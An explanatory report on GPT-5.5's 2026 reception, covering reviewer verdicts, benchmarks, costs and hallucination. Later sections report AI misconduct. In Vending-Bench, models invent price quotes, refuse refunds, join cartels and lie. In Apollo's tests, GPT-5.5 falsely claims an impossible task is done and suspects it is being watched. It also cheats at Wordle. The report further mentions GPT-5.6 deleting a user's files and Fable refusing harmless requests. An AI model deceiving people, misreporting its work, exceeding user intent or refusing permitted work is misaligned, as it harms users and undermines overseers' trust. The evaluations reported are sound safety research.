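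Claude contributed to OpenAI's apparently decisive win. According to the score table in Every's *Senior Engineer Benchmark*, GPT-5.5 was carrying out a plan written by Opus 4.7 instead of its own. The result is good evidence that GPT-5.5 could turn a sound plan into working software much better than Opus could, but it doesn't show that GPT-5.5 would have won with its own plan.

GPT-5.5 also did worse than Opus 4.7 in one important part of the test, which awarded up to 25 points for proving that the new version worked, keeping the tests that guarded against past failures, and documenting any gaps honestly. GPT-5.5 earned 7 of these points and Opus 4.7 earned 10. GPT-5.5 led by 55.5 points to 23.5 on everything else. Its weaker result here is surprising because Every had praised it for checking its work before moving on, but a model can run its own checks without leaving the evidence that another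 engineer would need.

The benchmark covers only one kind of job, and Every's wider testing produced a more even result. GPT-5.5 was much faster than Opus 4.7 and made better dashboards. Opus seemed to write better plans and showed better design judgment. In March, Every reported that GPT-5.4 won all of its planning tests, so the lead in planning may have passed from OpenAI to Anthropic within seven weeks.

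Five members of Every's staff gave separate verdicts on GPT-5.5. Dan Shipper made it his first choice for every coding task and most other work, and Naveen Naidu made it his default for almost everything. Katie Parrott, who hadn't used ChatGPT for writing in almost a year, switched to it because its drafts had a clearer structure and were easier to revise. Mike Taylor kept Opus as his main model but used GPT-5.5 for routine consulting documents. Kieran Klaassen respected its engineering but thought its designs could feel random as a whole, even when the details were good. He also wanted it to be better at filling in missing information when it started from scratch.

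### Did it really use fewer tokens?

The choice between the companies also depended on cost. OpenAI argued that lower token use and fewer retries would help offset its doubled price.

Many users had the opposite impression. One told Mowshowitz that GPT-5.5 used up a $20 subscription very quickly, and another that it reached the limits noticeably faster than GPT-5.4. These users and OpenAI's claim about tokens could both be right, because a company can deduct more from a subscription's usage allowance for each token of a more expensive model. Mistakes in the harness can also use up the allowance. In July, OpenAI said it had deducted more from Codex users' allowances than intended after enlarging GPT-5.6's context window, as Mowshowitz reported in *Better Call Sol The Workhorse*.

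OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, examined what customers paid when their most-used model changed from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. Their costs rose by 49% to 92%.

The change in answer length depended on the length of the prompt. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 costs 49 to 92 percent more than its predecessor* reported that answers were 19% to 34% shorter for inputs over 10,000 tokens, but 52% longer for inputs of 2,000 to 10,000 tokens. Below 2,000 tokens the length hardly changed, so the cost nearly doubled. OpenAI's claim therefore held up best for long prompts, which coding agents often send with files and a record of earlier steps. Even there, the savings didn't cover the price increase, because with input and output prices both doubled, a job would have to use half as many tokens to cost the same.

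OpenRouter's comparison is limited because its April figures cover at most the first week of API access, and people may have given the new model harder work. The Decoder lists the costs as averages per million tokens, which wouldn't capture any savings from needing fewer attempts to finish a job.

Shorter answers also save less money in a coding agent than in a chatbot. In preliminary figures from Kan and colleagues, Codex read about 80 tokens for every token it wrote, and Claude Code read about 100. At GPT-5.5's standard prices, 80 input tokens cost about 13 times as much as one output token, although discounts for repeated input narrow the gap. Kan and colleagues thought Codex was probably cheaper to run than Claude Code because it consumed less input overall. GPT-5.5 could therefore cost more than GPT-5.4 and still compete with Claude on price.

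### What happened when Fable and GPT-5.6 arrived

GPT-5.5 closed a gap with Anthropic but did not make OpenAI the clear leader. Most of these reviewers now thought OpenAI had the better model for part of their work. A few, such as Shipper, moved nearly everything to GPT-5.5. Mowshowitz, Ball and many of the engineers at SemiAnalysis kept using both companies' models, and Mowshowitz's followers still preferred Claude.

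Anthropic moved ahead again in June with Claude Fable 5. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Mowshowitz called it the best model in the world by a substantial amount. He still ranked GPT-5.5 and the newer Claude Opus 4.8 as the two best models below Fable's class. On Every's coding benchmark, Fable scored 91, compared with 63 for Opus 4.8 and 62.5 for GPT-5.5 working from a borrowed plan.

Anthropic's Fable was stronger than GPT-5.5, but its safety filters refused some harmless requests or passed them to Opus 4.8. Dylan Patel, who runs SemiAnalysis, said the refusals annoyed several of the firm's heaviest users so much that they seriously tried Codex and came to prefer it to Opus 4.8. His account suggests that the firm's switch to a mixture of models in April had not reached everyone there. Three days after Fable's release, the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw it temporarily, which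 left GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 as the strongest options again.

sdmat's prediction largely came true with GPT-5.6. The software engineer Addy Osmani wrote in July that GPT-5.6 Sol's gains came from post-training, not a bigger base model. He thought it fixed most of GPT-5.5's annoying problems with following intent. The investor Matt Shumer also found that it needed far less supervision, and that returning to GPT-5.5 felt like "a huge regression" in this respect (*My GPT-5.6 Review*, 2026). But Petr Baudis, who had complained in March that GPT-5.4 misread obvious requests, still found OpenAI's models too literal to enjoy talking to.

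More initiative also brought risks. In OpenAI's safety tests, GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did. Shumer reported that Sol accidentally deleted almost all the files on his Mac, and said he trusted Fable far more.

Reviewers continued to divide their work between models, but not always in the same way. Mowshowitz still considered Fable the best model in July and described it as the planner and manager, with Sol as the "workhorse" that carried out clear instructions. Parrott (2026), in *Vibe Check*, reported that Every preferred Sol for close collaboration and gave Fable the assignments it wanted to hand off completely. Axios' *GPT-5.6 buzz builds with launch imminent* (2026) also found reviewers who suggested using the two for different tasks. Some people Mowshowitz quoted had moved entirely to Codex and Sol, which he thought was clearly a mistake unless they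 couldn't afford both subscriptions.

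## Why did other reviewers see only a modest improvement?

Some people who liked GPT-5.5 could hardly tell it from GPT-5.4. They might have meant that test scores barely rose, that their own work went only a little better, or that the model fell short of the rumours. Matt Shumer said only that he rarely noticed the difference in his own work. Dwayne Charrington, who writes the blog I Like Kill Nerds and describes himself as a front-end developer, made all three complaints.

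### A large upgrade that was hard to feel

Shumer had early access and dated his review 16 April, a week before the launch. In *My GPT-5.5 Review* (2026), he called the model a big upgrade "that doesn't always feel like one". GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 already did ordinary programming jobs very well, and Opus often did too, so a better model had little room to impress him.

He thought GPT-5.5 was significantly better on problems the older models couldn't solve, but that 99% of the time people wouldn't need the extra ability. The 99% was a figure of speech, but taken literally, it means that someone who gives a model 20 tasks a week would need GPT-5.5 about once every five weeks.

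The improvement in security surprised Shumer most. In his tests, GPT-5.5 found serious vulnerabilities that earlier GPT models and Opus had missed. It did best when he named the kind of flaw to look for, and worse when he asked a vague question such as whether the code was secure. He didn't say how many flaws it found. He considered GPT-5.4-Cyber, a specialised OpenAI model, even stronger in a suitable harness.

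The UK's AI Security Institute also described GPT-5.5 as one of the strongest models it had tested on cyber tasks, according to the title of its evaluation, which is listed in gwern.net's *‘GPT-5.5’ directory*. Few users would have noticed this strength in daily work, because a missed vulnerability usually causes no visible problem until someone exploits it. A programmer may never learn that the older model missed one.

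Shumer's verdict on design was more mixed. He found GPT-5.5 good at extending an existing website or copying a mock-up, and he began using OpenAI's image model, GPT-Image-2, to draw the mock-ups. He still preferred Opus for most front-end work (the parts of a program that users see) because it could design new elements without a picture to follow. He didn't say which version of Opus he used, but his review is dated the day Anthropic released Opus 4.7, so he had probably done most of his testing with an older version.

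He also found that medium and high reasoning effort worked much better than before. A programmer who used to choose xhigh could now get a good answer at a lower setting, so the improvement would be a shorter wait. OpenAI's launch scores don't show this benefit because they all come from xhigh.

GPT-5.5 Pro disappointed Shumer in some ways. Mollick had considered Pro's speed an advantage, but Shumer wanted it to spend more time thinking. It sometimes seemed less thorough to him than earlier Pro models, and it wrote in a choppy style with each sentence on its own line. Once, when he was drafting a document for someone else, it included his private reasons for the wording in the text. The user sdmat also thought Pro had lost some of the rigour that made GPT-5.4 Pro exceptional on hard tasks.

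### Why a real gain can go unnoticed

Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-5.4 succeeded at 95% of a user's everyday tasks and GPT-5.5 at 97%. The failure rate would fall from 5% to 3%, a 40% reduction. But over 20 tasks, the expected number of failures would fall only from 1 to 0.6.

Chance can easily hide a difference that small. If the user gives each model 20 such tasks, and each task succeeds or fails independently, the better model will have fewer failures about 45% of the time, the same number about 34% of the time, and more about 21% of the time, so more than half of these users would see no improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, a tester would need about 1,500 tasks for each model.

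The same improvement matters much more to a company that runs 100,000 tasks a month, which would have 2,000 fewer failures. It would also matter in a long job where every step has to work. With 20 independent steps, the chance of finishing without a mistake would be

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36% for the old model, and 0.97²⁰ ≈ 54% for the new one.

Real coding agents can correct some of their mistakes, so the true figures would differ. Still, someone who hands over long jobs is more likely to notice the upgrade than someone who asks for one small change at a time.

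Habit also hides improvements. People learn what a model can't do and stop asking for it. When a new model arrives, they keep giving it work the old one could already do, and the two models differ least on that work.

Frequent releases have a similar effect. Goldman described AI models as increasingly evolving through "continuous, incremental updates". Even if progress is fast, each release will look like a small improvement when the previous one came only seven weeks earlier. A user who had skipped several versions would have seen a much larger change.

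### Charrington's day in Codex

Charrington had much less time with the model than Shumer did. After using GPT-5.5 in Codex for most of a day, he wrote that it felt "a lot like GPT-5.4". He also relied on a table of published scores. For the reasons above, his day of use is weak evidence of how often the model failed, but it is fair evidence that the change wasn't obvious.

The table only partly supports him. On SWE-Bench Pro, the coding test he trusted most, GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, barely above GPT-5.4's 57.7%. But on Terminal-Bench 2.0, which he said resembled the work he did all day, the score rose from about 74% to 82.7%, which means about a third fewer failures. His everyday tasks may have been easier than the benchmark's, so that both models usually succeeded.

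He dismissed a third coding test, SWE-Bench Verified, because every leading model now scored in the high eighties. That was a good reason not to use it to choose between GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, which were about a point apart. But his own table showed a rise from 82.1% for GPT-5.4 to 88.7% for GPT-5.5, a larger gain than he acknowledged.

Some of the largest gains were in work that he and most other users rarely do. The score doubled on OpenAI's test of finding information in very long texts, but the test used inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens, according to gentic.news. Texts of that size are roughly as long as *War and Peace*, so the improvement wouldn't help someone fixing a button on a website.

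Charrington also made the upgrade look like worse value than it was. He listed GPT-5.4's output price as $5 per million tokens and said the price had risen sixfold. The old price was $15, so it had only doubled, as The Decoder reported. He added that GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer output tokens for coding. At the correct prices, the output for the same job would therefore cost 1.2 times as much as before, rather than 3.6 times as much at his prices.

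He may have been too generous about hallucination. He thought a 60% reduction in hallucinations compared with GPT-5.4 was the most valuable thing about the release, if it held up in use, but he didn't say which test produced the figure. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, an article from the online education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the model had difficulty distinguishing questions it could answer from those it couldn't. Both could be true, since a model can make fewer false statements overall and still guess when it lacks the answer. But without a source, the 60% figure is weak evidence.

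Despite his complaints, Charrington preferred GPT-5.5 in Codex to Opus 4.7 and advised readers to try it. He found that it picked up on context he hadn't spelled out, although many other users complained that it was too literal. He objected to how small the improvement was and to what people had said about it beforehand.

### What people expected from Spud

Expectations were high because Spud was a new base model. SemiAnalysis reported that, as April approached, San Francisco was full of rumours about Spud and Capybara, Anthropic's newest base model. The firm described Spud as OpenAI's first attempt to scale up pretraining since GPT-4.5, which it considered a failure.

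Claims about computing power may have raised expectations further. OpenAI and Nvidia both said the model was "trained" on a cluster of 100,000 advanced Nvidia chips. According to SemiAnalysis, this referred only to the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, and even that never used all the chips. Anyone who thought the whole cluster was used to pretrain the base model would have expected something much bigger.

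Charrington said that leakers on X had spent a month promising "big model smell", slang for the broad knowledge and good sense that users associate with very large models. By launch day, he wrote, half the AI internet expected a generational jump that would take the lead back from Anthropic. He thought GPT-5.5 lacked this quality. sdmat thought it had it, and found its common sense and general understanding better than GPT-5.4's. The term was too loosely defined to show who was right.

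Charrington mostly blamed the leakers for the excitement, but OpenAI had also encouraged it. Brockman told reporters on a press call at the launch that GPT-5.5 was "a new class of intelligence", according to Axios, and OpenAI put the same phrase under the title of its announcement. On the same call, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, promised "pretty significant" improvements in the short term and "extremely significant" ones in the medium term, which suggests that some of what people had hoped to get from Spud was still to come.

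If GPT-5.5 fell short of the rumours, that tells us as much about the rumours as about the model. Charrington drew a more interesting question from his disappointment, which was why a completely new base had felt like a polished version of the old one. He offered two explanations:

- OpenAI had released an early model on a foundation that it would develop much further. He guessed that GPT-6 would show the results in six to nine months.
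- The easy gains from scaling were gone, and every later release would feel like this one, however much money companies spent.

He leaned towards the first, and later releases supported it. OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 two months later, and Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI introduces GPT-5.6 to challenge Claude Mythos 5*, presented it as a rival to Anthropic's most powerful model. GPT-6 models were also available within his nine months. However, Osmani attributed GPT-5.6's gains to better post-training, so they aren't evidence that OpenAI gained more from scaling up pretraining.

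### Users who felt a large change

Many users thought GPT-5.5 was a much bigger improvement. The immunologist Derya Unutmaz, one of OpenAI's early testers, compared the arrival of GPT-5.5 Pro to that of o1-preview, the company's first reasoning model. A user named archivedvideos said GPT-5.5 was the biggest upgrade they had felt in a while, because it finished programming tasks in one attempt that used to take several.

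Some reviewers noticed changes that are obvious in almost every conversation. Forward Future, an AI newsletter, called the model "incredible" and said that its answers had become shorter, less formal and more human. The publication Every found speed the most obvious change. Differences in style and speed don't show that the model is right more often. Joern Stoehler, by contrast, couldn't see any difference from GPT-5.4, even in the writing style. Another user was confused to see X full of praise while colleagues complained about the model and went back to GPT-5.4 or Claude Code.

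The most useful replies came from people who had kept problems that GPT-5.4 couldn't solve. Dominik Peters went back to problems from old conversations about mathematics and found that GPT-5.5 seemed to solve many of them, though he still had to check the answers. A user called Andrew said that it immediately fixed difficult bugs that GPT-5.4 couldn't. These reports fit Shumer's view that the improvement shows on hard tasks.

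However, testing only old failures favours the new model. If GPT-5.4 can solve a certain kind of problem half the time, it will also solve about half of its past failures of that kind on a second attempt. GPT-5.4 might therefore have fixed some of the bugs that GPT-5.5 fixed if Andrew had asked it again.

A fairer test would run GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 on the same hard problems several times each, in the same harness and at the same reasoning effort. Each result should be checkable, such as whether a bug still occurs, and the checker shouldn't know which model produced it. A programmer could take the problems from a list of unfinished work, as long as the list included some that GPT-5.4 had never tried. If GPT-5.5 did much better on the hard problems but about equally well on routine jobs, Shumer would be right. If it did no better on either, Charrington's impression would hold for more than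 one day's work.

Whether the upgrade is worthwhile would still depend on the user. A security team or a mathematician could reasonably pay double for it, even if a developer who mostly makes small changes to websites ignores it.

Shumer's experience in July suggests that his explanation was incomplete. In April, he thought the difference was hard to feel because the previous models were already so good at normal work. Yet he felt the step to GPT-5.6 strongly, mainly because it needed so much less supervision. There had still been room for a noticeable improvement in ordinary work, and much of that improvement came with GPT-5.6 rather than GPT-5.5.

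## What did independent tests find at launch?

Shumer and Charrington judged GPT-5.5 mainly by using it. The testing firm Artificial Analysis, which found the model's hallucinations a weakness, also had early access and ran it at all five levels of reasoning effort. The firm's *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026), published on launch day, ranked GPT-5.5 first on its Intelligence Index, which combines ten benchmarks into a single score.

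The ten tests cover very different work:

- GDPval-AA asks for documents, spreadsheets and diagrams like those that office workers produce.
- Terminal-Bench Hard sets command-line tasks, and SciCode sets scientific programming problems.
- τ²-Bench Telecom simulates technical support for a phone company's customers.
- CritPt has 71 unpublished physics problems at PhD level. GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam ask expert-level academic questions.
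- AA-LCR tests reasoning over long texts, IFBench tests following instructions, and AA-Omniscience tests factual recall.

Artificial Analysis sends every model the same prompts, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, who founded DeepLearning.AI, has invested in Artificial Analysis. VentureBeat reported that the index gives equal weight to four categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general ability.

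Artificial Analysis had introduced this version of the index only a few months earlier, replacing three tests on which the best models scored close to the maximum. The change cut the top score from 73 to about 50. GPT-5.2 led the new version at first with 51.

GPT-5.5 at xhigh scored 60, three points above Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4, which had been tied at 57. The gain over GPT-5.4 was a third of the nine points OpenAI had gained in the four months since GPT-5.2.

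GPT-5.5 came first on Artificial Analysis's ten-test composite by scoring near the top on most of the tests. Artificial Analysis named only two on which it ranked first, Terminal-Bench Hard and GDPval-AA, and other OpenAI models beat it on CritPt and AA-LCR. A composite score doesn't show where a lead comes from, because a three-point gain in a simple average of ten tests can come from three points on every test or 30 on one. GPT-5.5's largest gains over GPT-5.4 were 14 points on AA-Omniscience and seven on τ²-Bench Telecom.

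Epoch AI, a research group, publishes another composite, the Epoch Capabilities Index, with confidence intervals. GPT-5.5 also led on this index, scoring 158.6 to 156.3 for Opus 4.7. But most of their intervals overlapped, with GPT-5.5's running from 156.4 to 165.9 and Opus 4.7's from 153.5 to 163.9. Two models can still differ when their intervals overlap, especially if much of the uncertainty affects both in the same way. Together, the two composites make it likely that GPT-5.5 was slightly ahead on benchmarks of this kind, but a lead this small is a poor reason to choose a model for a particular job.

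### What the lead cost

Artificial Analysis also added up what it paid to run the whole index. The price per token had doubled since GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.5 used about 40% fewer output tokens. If the bill consisted only of output tokens, it would be

2 × 0.6 = 1.2

times as large as before. The firm did find an increase of about 20%.

OpenRouter's customers fared much worse, with costs rising by 49% to 92%. GPT-5.5 probably did better on the index because the hard problems there, run at xhigh, require a lot of reasoning, so there was more to save.

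Changing the effort setting made a bigger difference than changing the model. The figures for GPT-5.5 (xhigh) and GPT-5.4 in this table are calculated from percentages that Artificial Analysis published, and the firm gave the other figures directly.

| Model and setting | Index score | Approximate cost to run the index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 60 | $3,400 |
| GPT-5.5 (medium) | 57 | $1,200 |
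| GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 57 | $2,800 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 57 | $4,800 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | $900 |

At its medium setting, GPT-5.5 scored 57 points on the index, matching Opus 4.7's highest setting at a quarter of the cost. Gemini matched both for even less. Medium is the default for developers, so a programmer who never changed the setting was using a model tied for second place. Raising GPT-5.5's score from 57 to 60 nearly tripled the cost.

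### Is a single score misleading?

Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, objected to such rankings altogether. He wrote that "comparing models by a single number hasn't made sense since 2024", because a model's intelligence now depends on how much computation it uses to answer. He wanted people to compare intelligence per token or per dollar.

The table supports him, since it includes two scores for GPT-5.5 and could have included five. The UK's AI Security Institute saw the same effect in its cybersecurity tests, where GPT-5.5's results were still improving when it reached the limit of 50 million tokens per attempt on one set of tasks and 100 million on another.

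Mowshowitz agreed that a full comparison should consider cost and speed as well as intelligence. But he thought it was still meaningful to ask what a model can solve with essentially unlimited computation. Many tasks require a minimum level of ability, and a model below that level will fail at them however cheap it is.

Whether Brown or Mowshowitz is right depends partly on whether a second attempt helps a cheap model. Suppose the cheap model solves half of a set of problems at $1 per attempt, and an expensive model solves 60% at $3. If the cheap model's failures are random, two attempts will solve 75% for at most $2 a problem, provided that someone can tell which answers are right, and Brown's measure is suitable. If it always fails on the same half, the second attempt wastes money, so Mowshowitz's measure is more suitable.

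GPT-5.5 also didn't clearly lead on intelligence per dollar. It looked excellent beside Opus 4.7, but Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 57 for about $300 less than GPT-5.5 did. OpenAI's claim to first place on the index relied on GPT-5.5's score at its most expensive setting, the kind of number Brown wanted people to stop comparing.

### More facts, and more guesses

In launch-day tests on AA-Omniscience, GPT-5.5 recalled more facts than any other model Artificial Analysis had tested, but when it didn't know an answer, it nearly always gave one anyway.

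The test in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) has 6,000 questions from law, health, business, software engineering and other professional fields, each with a short, exact answer. The model has no web search or other tools. It is told to answer only if it is confident, because not answering is better than being wrong. One sample question asks for the heating value of coal coke in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, so 25 counts as partly correct, 28.0 as incorrect, and "I'm not certain" as not attempted.

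The firm calculates three figures from the results. Accuracy is the share of all questions that the model gets right. The hallucination rate is the share of the *remaining* questions that it gets wrong, as opposed to partly right or unanswered. The Omniscience Index subtracts wrong answers from right ones. If *c* is accuracy and *h* is the hallucination rate, then

index = 100 × [*c* − *h*(1 − *c*)].

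Out of every 100 questions, GPT-5.5 got 57 right. Its hallucination rate of 86% applies to the other 43, so it gave about 37 wrong answers. Its index score was therefore 57 − 37 = 20. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* gives hallucination rates and index scores for the two main rivals, from which the same formula recovers their accuracy:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or unanswered | Omniscience Index |
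|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 57 | 37 | 6 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (max) | 46 | 20 | 35 | 26 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55 | 22 | 22 | 33 |

(Some rows don't add up to exactly 100 because of rounding.)

The 86% hallucination rate covers only the questions GPT-5.5 failed to answer correctly, so it doesn't mean that most of what the model writes is false. Among its answers that were clearly right or clearly wrong, about 39% were wrong, compared with 30% for Opus 4.7 and 29% for Gemini. That is a real disadvantage, but much smaller than the gap between 86% and Opus 4.7's 36% hallucination rate suggests. That gap is so large because Opus declined to answer many of the questions it didn't get right.

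The questions are also unusually hard. Artificial Analysis tested them on leading models and filtered them for difficulty. Jackson and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other sets of questions. People who ask ChatGPT about everyday subjects with web search on should see far fewer errors.

With 6,000 questions, the margin of error on GPT-5.5's accuracy is only about 1.3 percentage points. Its accuracy lead over Gemini is barely larger than that, but its hallucination rate is higher than Gemini's by far more than chance would explain.

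The ranking depends on how much a wrong answer matters. The index adds one point for a right answer and subtracts one for a wrong answer. If the penalty were less than about two-thirds of a point, GPT-5.5 would overtake Opus 4.7. Someone collecting ideas to check later might reasonably prefer GPT-5.5, which gives more right answers. A lawyer who needs to know when the model is unsure would be better off with Opus or Gemini. The index can also reward too much caution. A model that refused every question would score zero, which would have placed it fourth out of 36 in the test's first results.

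In those first results, from November 2025, GPT-5 at high effort had an accuracy of 39% and a hallucination rate of 81%. By April, accuracy had risen by 18 points, but the hallucination rate was no better. Artificial Analysis said GPT-5.5's improvement over GPT-5.4 also came mostly from knowledge, with only a modest reduction in hallucination.

OpenAI measured the problem differently, using ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. GPT-5.5's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct than GPT-5.4's, but its responses contained an error only 3% less often, because it made more claims per response. This could explain why some users found the model more truthful while others noticed errors just as often.

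### Where it led and where it trailed

Coding results varied by test. Cline, which makes a coding agent, confirmed OpenAI's score of 82.7% on the command-line test Terminal-Bench 2.0, slightly above the 82% of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that few people could use. Artificial Analysis also ranked GPT-5.5 first in its own tests on the related Terminal-Bench Hard, so the model's lead over Opus 4.7 probably did not come only from Anthropic's no-thinking setting.

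SWE-Bench Pro gave nearly the opposite result. GPT-5.5 scored 58.6%, below Opus 4.7 at 64.3% and far below Mythos at 77.8%, although the memorisation OpenAI pointed to may account for part of Claude's lead.

OpenAI left SWE-Bench Pro out of the short table at the top of its announcement and instead included Expert-SWE, an internal test of programming jobs that take people a median of 20 hours. GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on Expert-SWE, and GPT-5.4 scored 68.5%. SemiAnalysis suspected that OpenAI switched tests because GPT-5.5 did poorly on SWE-Bench Pro. Expert-SWE may be a good test of long jobs, but OpenAI published no rival's score on it, so the results don't show which company was ahead.

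GPT-5.5's clearest win was on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. It scored 85.0%, just above the previous best of 84.6% by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. It cost $1.87 per puzzle, about a seventh of the $13.62 that Google's model cost. The small gain in score and large drop in price are a good example of what Brown meant.

That skill did not carry over to ARC-AGI-3, in which a model has to work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how both models mistook new games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 treated a game about key combinations as the arcade game *Breakout* and scored 0%. Opus 4.7 misunderstood what its clicks did in another game but still finished the first level in 37 moves, because the level happened to be forgiving.

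GPT-5.5 scored 67.1% on WeirdML, which tests whether a model can write machine-learning programs for unusual data. That was up from 57.4% for GPT-5.4 but well below Opus 4.7's 76.4%. All the models ran without reasoning, so the test is weak evidence about how GPT-5.5 performs with reasoning, which is how most reviewers used it.

Testers gave each model five attempts at every question in ZeroBench, a visual test. GPT-5.5 got 10% of the questions right all five times, compared with 8% for GPT-5.4 and 4% for Opus 4.7. But it got 22% right at least once, compared with 23% for GPT-5.4. If these small differences are real, GPT-5.5 was more consistent than GPT-5.4 but did not solve more of the questions.

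Before GPT-5.5, two tests built on the same office tasks had different leaders. In OpenAI's GDPval results, which count how often a model's work equals or beats a professional's, GPT-5.4 scored 83.0% and Opus 4.7 scored 80.3%. In Artificial Analysis's GDPval-AA, where an AI judge compares the models' work with each other's and picks the better one, Opus 4.7 was rated 1753 and GPT-5.4 1674. GPT-5.5 came first on both, though its lead over Opus on GDPval-AA was only about 30 points at the xhigh setting and almost nothing at high. Mowshowitz suspected that GDPval was nearly saturated, with the remaining differences mostly noise and matters of taste.

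Government testers found progress in cybersecurity but disagreed about how much. The UK's AI Security Institute called GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on its shorter tasks, but noted that the lead was within the margin of error. GPT-5.5 solved 90.5% of the expert-level tasks, plus or minus 12.9 points, when given five attempts at each, and GPT-5.4 solved 71.4%, plus or minus 19.8. Those percentages are consistent with a set of just 21 tasks, of which GPT-5.5 solved 19 and GPT-5.4 solved 15. GPT-5.5 also completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in one of ten attempts, which GPT-5.4 had never done. The institute estimated that the attack would take an expert 20 hours, but the simulation had no active defenders. Experts at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation who worked with GPT-5.5 directly saw only a marginal improvement over the older GPT-5.3-Codex.

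### Running a vending machine

Vending-Bench measures whether a model can keep a business going for a long time, which short questions can't test. In the version that Andon Labs used, the model runs a simulated vending machine for a year. It orders stock, sets prices, negotiates with suppliers and handles problems such as late deliveries, and its score is the average of five runs, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*.

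GPT-5.5 came third when it ran the business alone. It did better than GPT-5.4, about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and worse than Opus 4.7. In Vending-Bench Arena, where several models compete for customers, it made more money than Opus 4.7 and took first place.

Andon Labs was more interested in how the models made money. Opus 4.7 invented price quotes from other suppliers to get lower prices, while GPT-5.5 cited real prices. Customers sent both models hundreds of refund requests for faulty items, and GPT-5.5 paid all of them while Opus paid none.

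GPT-5.5 avoided the particular deceptions that Andon Labs had found in Claude, but it wasn't entirely honest. It joined price cartels, and Mowshowitz noted that it sometimes lied when confronted about them.

Opus cheated in the single-player version, but it apparently won because it was better at the business. Andon Labs calculated that refusing refunds gained Opus only about $424, and that lying to suppliers led to worse deals than negotiating honestly.

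People disagreed about whether the lies should count against Opus. Each model had instructions to "do whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance, and Opus may have recognised that it was playing a game, in which a person might also bluff. Mowshowitz raised this possibility but pointed out that a clever player would build trust early and lie near the end, whereas Opus lied throughout. He wanted someone to put Claude in charge of a real business with similarly low stakes. Until then, the results are better evidence of how the two models follow a ruthless instruction than of how they would treat real customers.

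Anthropic's next model provided more evidence of a link between skill and honesty. For Opus 4.8, the company dropped training in business skills and in dealing with hostile agents because it had contributed to dishonesty. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reported that the earlier deception had disappeared but that the model also performed worse. The lies had earned little, so Opus 4.8 may have done worse because the dropped training had also taught useful skills. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reported that Opus 5 again invented competitors' quotes and broke 11 truces with rivals, compared with two for OpenAI's model.

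### False reports of finished work

Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, gave GPT-5.5 a programming task that was impossible to complete. OpenAI reported in its system card that the model lied about completing the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3-Codex.

This matters most to the people OpenAI had encouraged to hand over whole jobs. Someone who watches every step will notice that a program doesn't work, but a user who comes back after an hour may have only the model's final report, and will have to run the program or read the code to check whether the report is true.

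The 29% applies only to a task no model could finish, so it is not an estimate of how often GPT-5.5 misreports ordinary work. Apollo tested a version close to the final one and found no deceptive actions in any of its other tests for concealing important information. Apollo concluded that GPT-5.5 did not pose a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models.

Apollo's more reassuring results may be less reliable because GPT-5.5 sometimes seemed to suspect it was being tested. Its output suggested that it suspected an alignment test in 22.1% of samples, up from 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4. In one test, Apollo gave the model a reason to score below 50% on purpose. It scored 99.6%, which looks like honest effort, but in 52% of those samples it showed signs of suspecting a test, and it sometimes correctly named the kind of test. A model might behave better than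 usual when it suspects it is being observed, so this suspicion would cast doubt on the good results, but it is a less plausible explanation for a high rate of lying.

Apollo's result is consistent with the vending-machine test, because GPT-5.5 could succeed in business without inventing quotes but had no honest way to succeed at Apollo's task. AI Digest, which runs a public experiment with AI agents, gave GPT-5.5 that day's Wordle, a word-guessing puzzle. The incentive to cheat was weaker than in Apollo's task, but the model immediately cheated to get the answer.

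### Five weeks in first place

GPT-5.5 lost first place on the Intelligence Index on 28 May 2026, 35 days after its release. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 61.4, 1.2 points higher than GPT-5.5's. Anthropic also took back the lead on GDPval-AA, where GPT-5.5 had been narrowly ahead.

The change was less clear on Epoch AI's index, where GPT-5.5 still led Opus 4.8 by 158.6 to 158.3, with almost identical confidence intervals. According to Epoch AI, no model has led the index for much more than three months since GPT-4, which led for about a year from March 2023.

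In June, Artificial Analysis changed its index to put more weight on long tasks for agents. GPT-5.5's score fell from 60 to 55, although the model was the same. Artificial Analysis (2026) placed it one point behind Opus 4.8 and five behind Claude Fable 5, which was unavailable at the time. GPT-5.5 was still cheaper than Opus 4.8, at $0.99 per task compared with $1.78.

GPT-5.5 may have ranked behind Opus 4.8 solely because it hallucinated more. The index's new formula gave 4% of the weight to avoiding wrong answers on AA-Omniscience, where GPT-5.5's hallucination rate was about 50 percentage points higher. That difference would have lowered its score by two points, twice the gap between the models. But the formula also gave 8% of the weight to accuracy on the same test, where GPT-5.5 was about ten percentage points better. Different weights could have reversed the order of the two models.

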